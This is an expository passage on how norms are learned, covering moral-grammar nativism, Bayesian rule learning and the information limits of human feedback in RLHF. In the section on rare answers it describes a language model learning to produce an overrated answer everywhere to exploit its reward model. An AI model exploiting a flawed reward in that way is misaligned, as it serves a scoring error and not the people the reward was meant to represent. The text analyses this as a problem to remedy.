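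Choosing a grammar may take very little information. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 how much information an English speaker has to learn, and concluded that nearly all of it concerns words, above all their meanings, and very little concerns syntax. Setting 62 two-way parameters takes at most 62 bits, and picking out one conjunction on the 20 features of the confidentiality example takes only about 32. These counts leave out whatever is needed to provide the set of options. They are also a poor measure of how hard the search is. Three bits are enough to pick English out of Gibson and Wexler's eight grammars, but their learner can still fail to find it.

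### Switches for norms

A designer could use the same idea in a system that learns norms, whether or not it is the right theory of grammar. Suppose one switch decides whether a speaker's agreement lifts the duty of confidence, whatever the information is about. The example of the friend who told of her engagement in confidence and agreed to have it passed on would then settle all 131,072 cases in which the speaker has agreed to the sharing of a confidence and nobody is in danger, while a learner that treated every case separately would learn about only one of them.

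The same link spreads mistakes. If a tired judge marked the engagement "forbidden", the learner would get all 131,072 cases wrong, an eighth of the total. With separate switches for health and for everything else, the learner would need two judgements instead of one, but a mistake would affect only half as many cases. And if people treat agreement differently for medical matters, the single switch has no correct setting, just as a single head parameter has no correct setting for German.

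Setting the switch gradually protects against the occasional bad judgement. Under Yang's update rule with γ = 0.1, the learner would need 22 consistent judgements to reach 95 per cent confidence, which is still very few for 131,072 cases. The judgements could concern salaries, debts or illnesses, provided the designer was right that agreement works the same way for all of them.

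## Do people need innate moral rules to learn norms?

A designer who gives a learner switches for norms has already decided which cases belong together. Some philosophers and psychologists think evolution built similar groupings into people. They say every child is born with part of a moral grammar, an unconscious system of rules and concepts for judging acts, and couldn't learn her community's norms without that innate part. Their opponents think emotions, general reasoning ability and plenty of correction from adults are enough.

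### The analogy with grammar

Speakers can judge whether a sentence they have never heard is grammatical, though they usually can't state the rule they are using. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that people's sense of justice might work in a similar way. Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser later developed the comparison into a theory of how people acquire morality.

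Much of their evidence comes from trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the bystander case, somebody can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think it is permissible to turn the trolley but not to push the man, although both actions kill one person and save five.

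In 2007 Hauser, Mikhail and three colleagues published several thousand website visitors' judgements of these cases and two others. In the additional cases, the side track loops back towards the five people, so turning the trolley saves them only if something on the loop stops it.

| Case | How the one person dies | His death is | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley hits him on a side track | a side effect | about 85% |
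| Footbridge | Somebody pushes him, and his body stops the trolley | a means | about 12% |
| Loop with a large man | The trolley hits him, and his body stops it | a means | about 56% |
| Loop with a heavy object | The trolley hits him just before the object stops it | a side effect | about 72% |

In both loop cases somebody throws a switch and one man dies. They differ in whether the plan needs his body to stop the trolley, and the 16-point gap between them suggests that people care about this. But the gap between the bystander and footbridge cases is 73 points, and more than half of the visitors accepted using the man on the loop as a means. Much of the reluctance about the footbridge therefore seems to come from something else, such as the physical act of pushing.

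In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) explains judgements like these with two legal rules that people know without realising it. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact with a person who hasn't agreed to it. The other, the principle of double effect, makes an exception when the harm is only a side effect of pursuing a good end, the good outweighs the harm, and there is no better way to achieve that end. To apply these rules, a person has to work out what caused what, and which effects the agent intended rather than merely foresaw.

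Mikhail's theory relies on two arguments. The argument for moral grammar is that people can judge an unlimited range of new cases, so their minds must contain rules and concepts that generate the judgements. In the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, Mikhail and Harman suggest that some of this knowledge is innate, because parents don't teach their children the principle of double effect and few could state it. Someone could accept the first argument and reject the second, because people might have learned their moral grammar.

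A poverty argument also has to show that children know a rule before they have had enough evidence to learn it. The trolley judgements came largely from adults, who had years of moral experience. Children as young as three consider intentions when they judge acts with the same result, but this is much simpler than applying the principle of double effect. Mikhail himself calls the evidence for an innate moral faculty inconclusive, but says that together it gives the theory at least modest support.

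### How much correction children get

Dwyer instead based her poverty argument on the distinction between moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, and conventions, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Children draw this distinction by the age of two or three. They regard breaches of moral rules as more serious and more harmful, and as wrong even if somebody in authority allows them. Parents don't explain the distinction, and they punish breaches of both kinds of rule. Their methods also vary a great deal, yet children all over the world seem to learn the distinction. Dwyer concluded that the capacity to draw it is innate.

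The philosopher Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, replies that children get plenty of evidence of the difference between moral rules and conventions. He cites studies showing that parents of three-year-olds tend to assert their power and appeal to rights when a child breaks a moral rule, and to reason about social order when she breaks a convention. Other children respond differently too. They tease a child who wears pyjamas to school, but get angry at one who starts fights.

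Dwyer could answer that a child still has to generalise from the few wrongs she has seen. She may learn that bullying is wrong by doing it, but she can't learn about axe murder or embezzlement that way. Prinz says she doesn't have to, because adults tell her not to harm others, which covers the new cases. He challenges nativists, who think moral knowledge is innate, to name a generalisation that children make without enough instruction.

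This reply works better against Dwyer than against Mikhail. "Don't harm others" would forbid turning the trolley as well as pushing the man. To learn the difference from adults, a child would need to see them react differently to harm as a means and harm as a side effect, which they plausibly do. For example, a girl who splashes her brother when she jumps into a pool may be scolded less than one who splashes him to make him get out. But the argument depends on how common such reactions are, and Prinz's evidence doesn't include a count of them.

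Prinz also considers the nearest thing to an experiment on a child without moral training. In 1799 a boy of about 12, later named Victor, came out of a French forest where he had apparently grown up alone. His teacher, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, once tested him by suddenly punishing him after two hours of good work. Victor, who normally submitted to punishment when he had earned it, fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as proof that Victor had a sense of justice, but by then Itard had long been punishing him for stealing. Prinz adds that even rats can react violently when punishment replaces a reward they expect.

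The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2010 that adults make norms easier to learn by organising the environment children grow up in. Like Prinz, he thinks there is no persuasive poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for morality, although he accepts that the capacity for moral thinking develops reliably and probably evolved.

Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob objected in 2007 to comparing moral judgement with grammar. They concluded from the evidence that moral judgement isn't a separate mental faculty, lacks the hierarchical structure of grammar, and doesn't vary between cultures through parameters. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2011) defend the analogy against a critique by Prinz and Ron Mallon, and call some of the objections premature because so little is known about moral psychology. That lack of knowledge is a reason to keep testing the theory without assuming it is true.

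### Three things that could be innate

In 2008 Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, distinguished three models of how innate structure could shape the content of norms. They make different predictions about how much norms vary:

- If specific rules are innate, every culture should have them in much the same form.
- If the innate part consists of principles with parameters, cultures should differ in a limited number of ways, as languages do when they put the verb before or after its object.
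- If it consists only of weak biases, which make some norms easier to learn or more likely to spread, the same themes should keep recurring, with no fixed limit on how the details vary.

Sripada favoured weak biases, and the cultural differences that Prinz describes are hard to reconcile with fixed rules. Among the Ilongot of Luzon, a boy used to become a man by beheading an innocent person from the next village. About 20 per cent of the world's married couples are cousins, though other societies condemn such marriages as incest. Nearly everyone avoids incest within the immediate family, but one large survey found that only 44 per cent of cultures had a taboo against it. Prinz suggests that people have an innate tendency to avoid incest, and that some cultures turned this tendency into a moral rule.

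Experiments on sharing also show differences of degree. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45 per cent on average. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26 per cent on average, and their most common offer was 15 per cent. These amounts don't look like the result of a parameter with only two settings. A parameter could take any value between 0 and 100 per cent, but then learners would no longer have the short list of options that was supposed to make learning easy.

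Nativists can fall back on a general pattern such as "don't harm X unless P", leaving each culture to decide who X is and what counts as P. Prinz objects that the exceptions include punishment, conquest, beauty and fun, so the pattern amounts to "don't do harm except when it's all right to". A pattern that allows any exception can express every possible norm about harm, so it doesn't narrow the hypothesis space. It can help a learner only if it makes some exceptions more likely than others, in which case it is the kind of bias Sripada proposed.

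A weak bias can have a large effect over many generations. If it raises the odds of a norm's survival by 2 per cent in each generation, those odds increase about sevenfold over 100 generations. Shaun Nichols, another philosopher, found an example in Erasmus's sixteenth-century etiquette manual. Its rules against disgusting behaviour were more likely to have survived than its other rules.

A weak bias helps an individual child much less. With an error limit of 5 per cent, the bound for learners with a prior implies that a bias making the right norm ten times as probable in advance saves her only about 46 samples. If children need far more help than that, the theory needs another source for it, perhaps rich input or other biases they share with their parents.

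Mikhail thinks people need more innate help. *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), his reply to Sripada, argues that critics underestimate what children learn because they think of it as simple commands like "share your toys". He believes even young children's moral knowledge resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. If he is right, a child needs more information than Sripada assumed. But the complexity of a rule doesn't show whether that information is innate or learned. English irregular verbs are complicated too, and children learn them from the speech they hear.

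### Learning a rule from its violations

Nichols has tried to show that people could learn such distinctions by ordinary statistical inference. Suppose a girl hears that Ann broke a school rule by leaving a toy on the stairs. The rule might forbid only leaving toys there, or also walking past a toy someone else left. Nichols calls the narrower rule act-based because it prohibits producing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. He calls the broader rule, which prohibits both, consequence-based.

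Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), gave participants examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked which other people had broken it. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, participants who saw only examples of people causing an outcome applied the rule to new acts and new outcomes of the same sort, but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome. When the examples included people who had let the outcome happen, participants inferred that the rule also prohibited letting it happen.

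Nichols and colleagues explain this with the size principle, which favours the narrowest rule that fits the examples. Suppose one rule forbids only causing an outcome, while a broader rule also forbids allowing it. If half of all breaches of the broader rule are cases of allowing the outcome, each example of somebody causing it favours the narrower rule by 2 to 1. After three such examples, a learner who began with no preference gives the narrower rule a probability of about 89 per cent.

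In transcripts of adults talking to young children, almost all the breaches that adults objected to were things a child had done, rather than things she had allowed to happen. A poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends on how much evidence of this kind children hear, and the transcripts suggest they hear enough to learn that rules are act-based. Toddlers also have many chances to prevent things, and the evidence would be weaker if they didn't. A toddler walks past other people's mess every day, and each time nobody complains, she gets some direct evidence that walking past it is permitted.

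These experiments don't fully explain the trolley judgements. Turning the trolley and pushing the man are both acts that kill someone, so the distinction between doing and allowing can't separate them. A learner would have to consider a third, still narrower rule that prohibits only intended harm. If every breach she heard about involved intended harm, the same reasoning would lead her to that rule. But she would already need to understand the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it. The size principle helps a learner choose among rules she can formulate, and Mikhail can reply that the ability to formulate them is innate.

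### Could people learn to expect act-based rules?

The size principle also seems too weak to explain one of the results. Participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of somebody deliberately causing an outcome, although on the assumptions above such an example favours that rule by only 2 to 1. They must have expected the rule to be act-based from the start. If their initial odds were 9 to 1, one example would raise them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

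The expectation that a new rule will be act-based could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn it from the many act-based rules they encounter. They call it an overhypothesis, a term the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in 1955. For example, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each has learned something about bags in general. If the first marble from a new bag is blue, they can conclude that the rest are probably blue. Similarly, someone who has found that most rules are act-based can interpret a new rule as act-based from one example.

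Ayars and Nichols tested this in three experiments:

1. Participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, followed by a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule prohibited allowing the outcome.
2. Participants learned either one or three consequence-based rules. Three had a stronger effect on how they interpreted the next rule.
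3. Participants read about laws that either did or did not punish people for accidents. Those who had read about laws that did were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern as the second experiment. A learner who starts by treating every possible proportion of consequence-based rules as equally likely gives the next rule a 67 per cent chance of being consequence-based after seeing one such rule, and an 80 per cent chance after seeing three. But the participants had already learned rules before the experiment. If they had counted 100 act-based rules from their earlier lives in the same way, three exceptions would have raised their expectation only from about 1 to 4 per cent. People must therefore either hold the bias quite weakly or keep separate expectations for different settings, perhaps because rules in a laboratory seem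 unlike rules at home.

The experiments show that the bias responds to evidence, but not that people learned it from evidence, because people could also revise an innate bias after seeing a few exceptions.

### Acts that nobody has mentioned

People also have to decide whether acts that no rule mentions are permitted. They could assume that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted, which Nichols and Gerald Gaus call natural liberty, or that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden, which Nichols and Gaus call residual prohibition. Suppose a hospital tells new staff they mustn't discuss diagnoses or home addresses with visitors. The staff will probably assume they may talk about the canteen. If the hospital had instead said they may discuss visiting hours and parking, they might think they weren't allowed to talk about the canteen.

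In experiments published in 2018, Nichols and Gaus found that participants who learned a set of rules from prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, while those who learned from permissions tended to infer residual prohibition. They had predicted this by assuming that people expect a teacher to choose helpful examples. A teacher describing a system in which most things are allowed would save time by listing the exceptions. Nichols's book *Rational rules* (2021), which brings together this programme of research, includes natural liberty among the principles that people can acquire by rational learning.

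Both principles give an answer for every act, but neither generalises from the examples. In the confidentiality example, natural liberty gives the bare list, which forbids only the two cases the judges forbade, and residual prohibition permits only the three they permitted. A learner needs to work out which kinds of act the judges had in mind before either principle is much use, and she needs some reason to believe they chose their examples to teach her something.

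### Learning whose welfare counts

Some norms concern how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Hiring your brother is corrupt in some societies and an obligation in others. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) built a computer model of a learner who infers such priorities from other people's choices. Like Mikhail, they compare moral learning to learning a grammar from limited evidence, but their learner infers most of the moral content from observation.

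The model assumes that people assign weights to six relationships: self, kin, members of their own group, everyone, people with whom they exchange favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. The value that person i places on person j is

value(i, j) = φ(i, j) + the sum of i's weights for every relationship between i and j,

where φ (phi) stands for any special attachment that the relationships don't explain. People then tend to choose whichever option has the greater total value to them, with some randomness.

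The learner uses these choices to infer how much weight people give to each other's welfare. Suppose a woman can give 10 units of welfare to her brother or 15 to a stranger, and she chooses her brother. She probably values each unit of his welfare at least one and a half times as much as a unit of the stranger's. From this, the learner can infer something about how she would treat her sister, and even a cousin the learner has never met. Because the model assumes that members of a group have similar weights, her choice also provides some information about her neighbours.

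These assumptions greatly reduce how much the learner has to estimate. The simulated society had 20 people in two groups. If the learner treated every relationship separately, she would have to estimate how much each person valued each of the other 19, which is 380 numbers. Using six weights per person reduces this to 120, and the averages for the two groups are only 12 numbers. In a society of 200 people, there would be 39,800 separate valuations but still only 12 group averages.

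In the simulations, the learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly by her relatives and her own group. She quickly inferred the weights that these people used, but remained very uncertain about the other group. She also quickly discovered who belonged to the cooperative community. She took longer to identify pairs of people who exchanged favours, and made more mistakes about them, because such pairs were rare.

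Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that the learner can approximate other people's moral theories from just a few observations. Even 500 observations is a lot for learning a single norm, but it's only slightly more than one for each of the 380 pairs. A more serious limitation is that the simulated people followed the model's own assumptions, so the right answer was certain to be among those the learner considered. The simulations show that such a learner could succeed in such a society, but they don't show that children learn this way.

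The learner also has to decide which values to adopt, since she can know what other people value without sharing their values. In the model, she moves her own weights towards those of the people she cares about. She also adjusts them to fit her attachments, so someone who comes to love a member of another group may start to value the whole group. In one set of simulations, a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to a randomly chosen person, and impartial values became dominant within three generations. When people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, the change took about ten generations. Without the adjustment for attachments, values changed little or not at all.

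The model does not cover rules that forbid an act whatever its consequences, so it leaves out most of what Mikhail wanted to explain. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest combining it with Nichols's work. They also propose that a machine could learn values in the same way. They warn that building in too little structure would make the machine learn slowly and generalise badly, while building in too much could leave it unable to represent the values people hold.

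### How much has to be innate?

Each of these accounts requires something innate. Mikhail's requires concepts such as means and side effect, and perhaps the principle of double effect. Prinz's requires only emotions, sociability and the capacity to learn from punishment, and he thinks none of these evolved for morality. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start their model with some concern for others, a way to weigh their interests, and the six relationships, but they leave open whether children could learn some of the relationships from more abstract knowledge.

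Nichols's learner needs the concepts of act, outcome and intention. With these, she needs only about 1.6 bits of information to choose among three rules, one against intending an outcome, one against causing it and one against allowing it. Nearly all of what she needs to know is therefore in the concepts. Children also use these concepts to predict what people will do, and would need them even if there were no moral rules. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people need any innate knowledge that is specific to norms.

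Experiments on adults can't settle whether people need innate moral rules, because adults have already learned from thousands of judgements. A more useful study would record how often adults treat intended harm differently from harm caused as a side effect when they talk to children, and test whether those children draw the same distinction. If the children drew it after hearing few or no relevant reactions, Mikhail's argument would be much stronger.

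Researchers could also compare children who grow up with different rules. An older child who looks after her siblings probably gets blamed more often than other children for what she allows to happen. If Ayars and Nichols are right, she should be slower to assume that a new rule is act-based. If the expectation that rules are act-based is innate, it should appear early in both groups, whatever each later learns.

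A third test would compare how easily children learn an artificial rule that permits harm as a means but prohibits it as a side effect with how easily they learn the reverse rule from the same number of examples. If children found the artificial rule much harder to learn, they would have a bias against it. To find out whether the bias is specific to morality, researchers would have to repeat the test with the rules of a game in which nobody gets hurt.

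## How much does one human judgement tell the learner?

A judge who answers "forbidden" or "permitted" gives the learner at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) points out that a comparison between two answers has the same limit. Most judgements carry much less than one bit, because judges make mistakes and because the learner could often have guessed the answer. Children who learn norms from adults also get explanations, stories and tones of voice, but a reward model usually gets only the choice.

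### Bits per judgement

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Suppose each labeller is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent. Two labellers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.726 when p is about 0.836, so each labeller would be right about 84 per cent of the time. The most information that a yes/no answer from such a judge can carry is

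1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

or about 0.36 bits. A judge who was right 95 per cent of the time could provide 0.71 bits, and one who guessed would provide none.

The figure of 84 per cent is too high if labellers tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who both favour confident-sounding answers will agree more often without being right more often.

Identifying one of Section 3's 9,921 conjunctions of at most three conditions takes 13.3 bits, so a learner that starts with no preference among them needs at least about 37 answers from judges like these. It needs at least about 89 to identify one of the 3.5 billion conjunctions of any length. Both minimums assume that every answer is as informative as possible.

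Answers about random cases are less informative. Only 1,351 of the 9,921 rules forbid any given case, so the learner assigns "permitted" a probability of 86 per cent before the first answer. That answer gives 0.57 bits on average if the judge is always right, and 0.18 bits if the judge is right 84 per cent of the time.

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but together they contain at most 18.5 bits of information, because there are only 362,880 ways to order nine answers. If a consistent judge prefers the first answer to the second and the second to the third, the learner can already infer that the judge prefers the first to the third.

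Developers could get more information from each comparison by allowing more replies. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let judges choose among four: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. A choice among four replies can carry up to two bits. A judge might call two answers incomparable if one protects Anna's privacy and the other gives Tom a warning he needs. Developers commonly discard such pairs, although the pairs show where two objectives conflict. But Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements gives a convex fitting problem, so a search for the best fit can get stuck at a worse one.

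### How quickly comparisons reveal a reward

The Bradley-Terry model treats judges' inconsistency as random and more common when two answers have similar scores. An accuracy of 83.6 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 points between the two scores.

This randomness is useful because it shows how much better one answer is. If every judge always preferred the better answer, comparisons could rank answers but not show how large the gaps between them were. Large gaps are hard to measure for the same reason. At a gap of three points, the better answer wins 95 per cent of the time, and estimating the gap takes about 5.5 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap near zero with the same precision.

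Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied how the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They describe each prompt and answer by d numbers, or features, and assume that the true score is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, these features are usually what remains after removing the last layer. The learner fits the weights to the judges' choices. With n comparisons, its error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

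C √((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on d or n. The error here is the typical difference between the estimated and true score gaps for the pairs that judges compared. Yao and colleagues note that no other method can improve on this rate in general. To keep the error the same when the number of features doubles, developers need about twice as many comparisons.

The error can be smaller if only a few features matter. Yao and colleagues show that if at most k of the d weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error is proportional to k ln(d/k)/n instead of d/n. The table leaves out the constants and the term for δ, so its rows can be compared with each other but not used as forecasts.

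| Features | Comparisons for an error of 0.1 points | Error after 33,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.02 points |
| 4,000 | 400,000 | 0.35 points |
| 4,000, of which 20 matter | 10,600 | 0.06 points |
| 4,000, of which 3 matter | 2,200 | 0.03 points |

An error of 0.35 points can turn an even choice into a prediction of 59 to 41. Going from 20 features to 4,000, a typical number for a model with several billion weights, multiplies the comparisons needed by 200. If the learner can assume that only 20 of the 4,000 features matter, it needs about 38 times fewer comparisons.

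Finding the 20 features is hard, because a learner that tried every set of 20 would have to fit more than 10^53 models. Yao and colleagues therefore also analyse a practical method that penalises the total size of the learner's weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Under an extra assumption about the data, this method is nearly as good as trying every set. Without that assumption, their guarantee is much weaker, and the same rough calculation gives about 1.7 million comparisons, more than when sparsity is ignored. They report that methods of this kind predicted preferences better than standard ones on real language-model data.

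The assumption also has to suit the features. The confidentiality norm has three conditions, but a network might spread one of them, "told in confidence", across hundreds of features. InstructGPT's reward training also changed the features, which these results don't cover.

Protecting the privacy of the people in the data requires still more comparisons. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves that a standard privacy guarantee, which limits how much any one record can affect the result, adds a separate term to the usual error.

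### Rare answers

Zhu and colleagues' bound covers only differences that appear in the comparisons. If judges never compare two answers that differ in whether somebody is in danger, the data provide no information about the weight on danger, even with millions of comparisons.

This is a particular problem when the language model is trained to get high scores. Suppose an unusual type of answer appears in only one comparison and happens to win. The reward model may give it a very high score, and the language model will then learn to produce it everywhere. Further comparisons between ordinary answers won't correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues construct examples in which a model that picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best possible average reward by at least 0.1, however many comparisons are collected.

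Their remedy, called pessimism, is to lower an answer's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. If the data cover the best answers well enough, the shortfall shrinks as √(d/n), the same rate as before. They suggest that the KL penalty used for InstructGPT has a similar effect, because it keeps the model close to answers it already gives.

They also found that OpenAI used its rankings inefficiently. Splitting each ranking into pairs leads to the right answer with enough data, but fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates from the same large sample.

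### Choosing the questions

A learner that chooses its questions can, in principle, halve the number of remaining rules with each answer. Fourteen error-free answers would then be enough to identify one of 9,921 rules, since 2^14 is 16,384. The bound for random cases was 244, which would only make it likely that the learner's rule was approximately right.

A learner that starts by asking about single cases cannot be sure of finding the rule in 14 questions, because only 1,351 rules forbid any given case and the answer "permitted" leaves 8,570. It does better once it knows of one breach, such as disclosing the friend's diagnosis, because only the 1,351 rules that forbid the disclosure remain. The learner can then ask about a case that differs from the disclosure in four features at once. If that case is also forbidden, none of the four features matters and 697 rules remain. If it is permitted,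 at least one of them matters and 654 remain. Changing several features at once, the learner needs at least 11 questions, compared with 20 if it changes one at a time.

Mistaken answers increase the number of judgements needed, because a single mistake can eliminate the true norm. With judges who are right 84 per cent of the time, developers could put each question to 13 people and use the majority answer. Fourteen questions would then take 182 judgements, with about a 3 per cent chance of at least one wrong majority. But adding more judges won't help if they share a misunderstanding.

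The bigger obstacle is constructing the questions. A neural network has no list of remaining rules for a question to divide in half. Changing one feature of a written case usually changes others. For example, rewriting a message to be about an emergency will also change its tone and length. Some combinations of features make no sense to a judge, such as a secret that is already in the newspapers.

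Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe two further problems for systems that act over many steps. The learner can't ask about an arbitrary situation, because it first has to reach it by acting. Many earlier methods with guarantees also look for the most informative comparison by solving an optimisation problem that is intractable even in small environments.

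Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead have the learner draw a possible reward function at random, with more variation where it is uncertain, and train a policy for that reward. A judge then compares the behaviour of this policy with that of the previous one. An improved version collects pairs in batches and asks only about those that would most reduce the learner's uncertainty. They report that a small number of comparisons gave results competitive with training on the true reward. Their theory assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is linear in known features, so the learner still needs a good description of the cases before it can choose among them.

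### Telling values from mistakes

A learner can't tell which human judgements were mistakes, however many it sees, unless it assumes something about how people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a strong version of this in 2018. They treated a person's behaviour as the result of a set of values and a planner, which turns those values into choices. The learner observes only the behaviour, and for any set of values, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

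Suppose judges usually mark down breaches of confidence but let them pass late in the afternoon. At least three explanations fit:

- The judges value confidentiality, and tiredness leads them to make mistakes.
- The judges value confidentiality in the morning and not in the late afternoon, and they make no mistakes.
- The judges value the exact opposite of what they choose, and they get every choice wrong.

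All three predict the same judgements in every future case, so more data can't distinguish between them. This problem is worse than the one in the confidentiality example with the salary and the knee, where a new judgement could eliminate a wrong rule.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that explanations like the second and third are almost as simple as possible. Once the learner has a description of the behaviour, adding "and this is exactly what they want" or "and this is exactly what they don't want" makes it only slightly longer. The first explanation needs a separate account of tiredness, so it is probably longer.

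People distinguish one another's values from their mistakes by using shared assumptions, such as that tired people are careless. A learner could use the same assumptions if it acquired them, possibly from pretraining on human text. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning values from behaviour, but it means the learner needs some bias about the judges as well as about the norm.

RLHF already includes an assumption of this kind. The Bradley-Terry model treats random inconsistency as error and everything systematic as preference. In the example above, a reward model that could detect the time of day would learn the second explanation. Developers can correct the model by marking the afternoon judgements as mistakes, but doing so adds their own opinion about what the judges value.

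### Feedback that is wrong in a few contexts

Even if judges are reliable on most subjects, they may go wrong in a small share of cases. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate how many queries it takes to deal with this. The calculation has two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better in a share α of contexts. In those contexts, labels lean one way or the other with probability ½ ± ε, and elsewhere they carry no information. If γ is the average loss from adopting the policy for the wrong world, then after n queries the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

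(γ/4) exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε).

Gaikwad then supposes that something flags the difficult contexts. Bringing the expected loss down to η would take at most

(1/(2αε²)) ln(γ/η)

queries. This count includes every context the system draws, although judges need to label only the flagged ones, a share α of the total.

Suppose 1 per cent of contexts are difficult and labels there split 60 to 40, so ε is 0.1. By the first formula, the loss can't fall to 1 per cent of γ before about 4,000 queries. By the second, the system has to draw about 23,000 contexts, and judges have to label about 230 of them.

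However, the second formula doesn't follow from the problem as Gaikwad defines it. Judges favour the better action 60 per cent of the time in one world and 40 per cent in the other, but the better action is also different in the two worlds. Suppose disclosing salaries is wrong in the first world and acceptable in the second. Judges then say "forbidden" 60 per cent of the time in both worlds, because they are mostly right in the first and mostly wrong in the second. The labels don't reveal which world the learner is in, so flagging these contexts doesn't help unless the flag also shows which way the judges are biased. The lower bound is still true, but it is far too low, because the loss never shrinks.

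The two formulas do fit a different problem, in which judges are unreliable in a few contexts but still right more often than not. Flagging is valuable there because judges can skip the 99 per cent of contexts from which the learner would learn nothing.

### More judges and artificial judges

Hiring more judges averages out their individual mistakes but leaves the ones they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, measure both effects. Their learner gets labels from M sources in each of K rounds. For each source, they add up over all rounds how far its probability of preferring one option differs from that of an ideal judge, and assume that this total is at most ω (omega). The learner's regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm's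 regret is at most

√(K/M) + ω,

and no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of the two terms.

With 10,000 rounds and a single source, the first term is 100. Using 25 sources reduces it to 20. If every source is off by one percentage point per round, ω is 100, and adding sources does not reduce it. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse. In one example that Shi and colleagues construct, regret grows with ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With these figures, ω√K is 10,000, so the learner could lose a substantial amount of reward in every round.

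Language models acting as judges can label answers cheaply, but they have known biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Adding a small number of human labels generally doesn't correct these biases. Suppose people prefer the longer answer half the time and an AI judge prefers it 60 per cent of the time. If developers mix 1,000 human labels with 99,000 from the AI judge, the longer answer will still be preferred in about 59.9 per cent of the combined labels.

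Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to correct for the AI judge's errors. They have the judge label the comparisons that people have labelled, measure how the training objective differs between the two sets of labels, and subtract that difference from the objective for the large dataset. In the example, the 1,000 shared comparisons would reveal a gap of about ten points, which the developers could then remove throughout the large dataset. The method also adjusts for differences between the answers in the two datasets. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, models trained this way performed almost as well as a model trained entirely on human labels. But the correction treats human labels as the truth, so it can't remove a bias that people share with the judge.

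### Raters who reward a different rule

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ethical Decision Head* that human feedback taught a simulated car a different rule from the one they intended. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a collision was unavoidable and the car had to continue, swerve left or swerve right. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, including speeds and the number of pedestrians in each path. The intended rule was to hit as few pedestrians as possible, which meant continuing in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. They used 160 scenarios for training and the other 40 for testing.

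Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one. Mbrice and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these choices. In training, they gave the model's score a weight of 0.7 and a fixed safety reward a weight of 0.3. The trained system followed the intended rule in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When they trained the system on a reward they had designed instead of human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

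Mbrice and colleagues say that the raters favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the system learned this preference accurately. The raters were not told to minimise casualties, so their choices were not mistakes by the standard they were given. A reward model should learn people's values even when they differ from the designer's rule.

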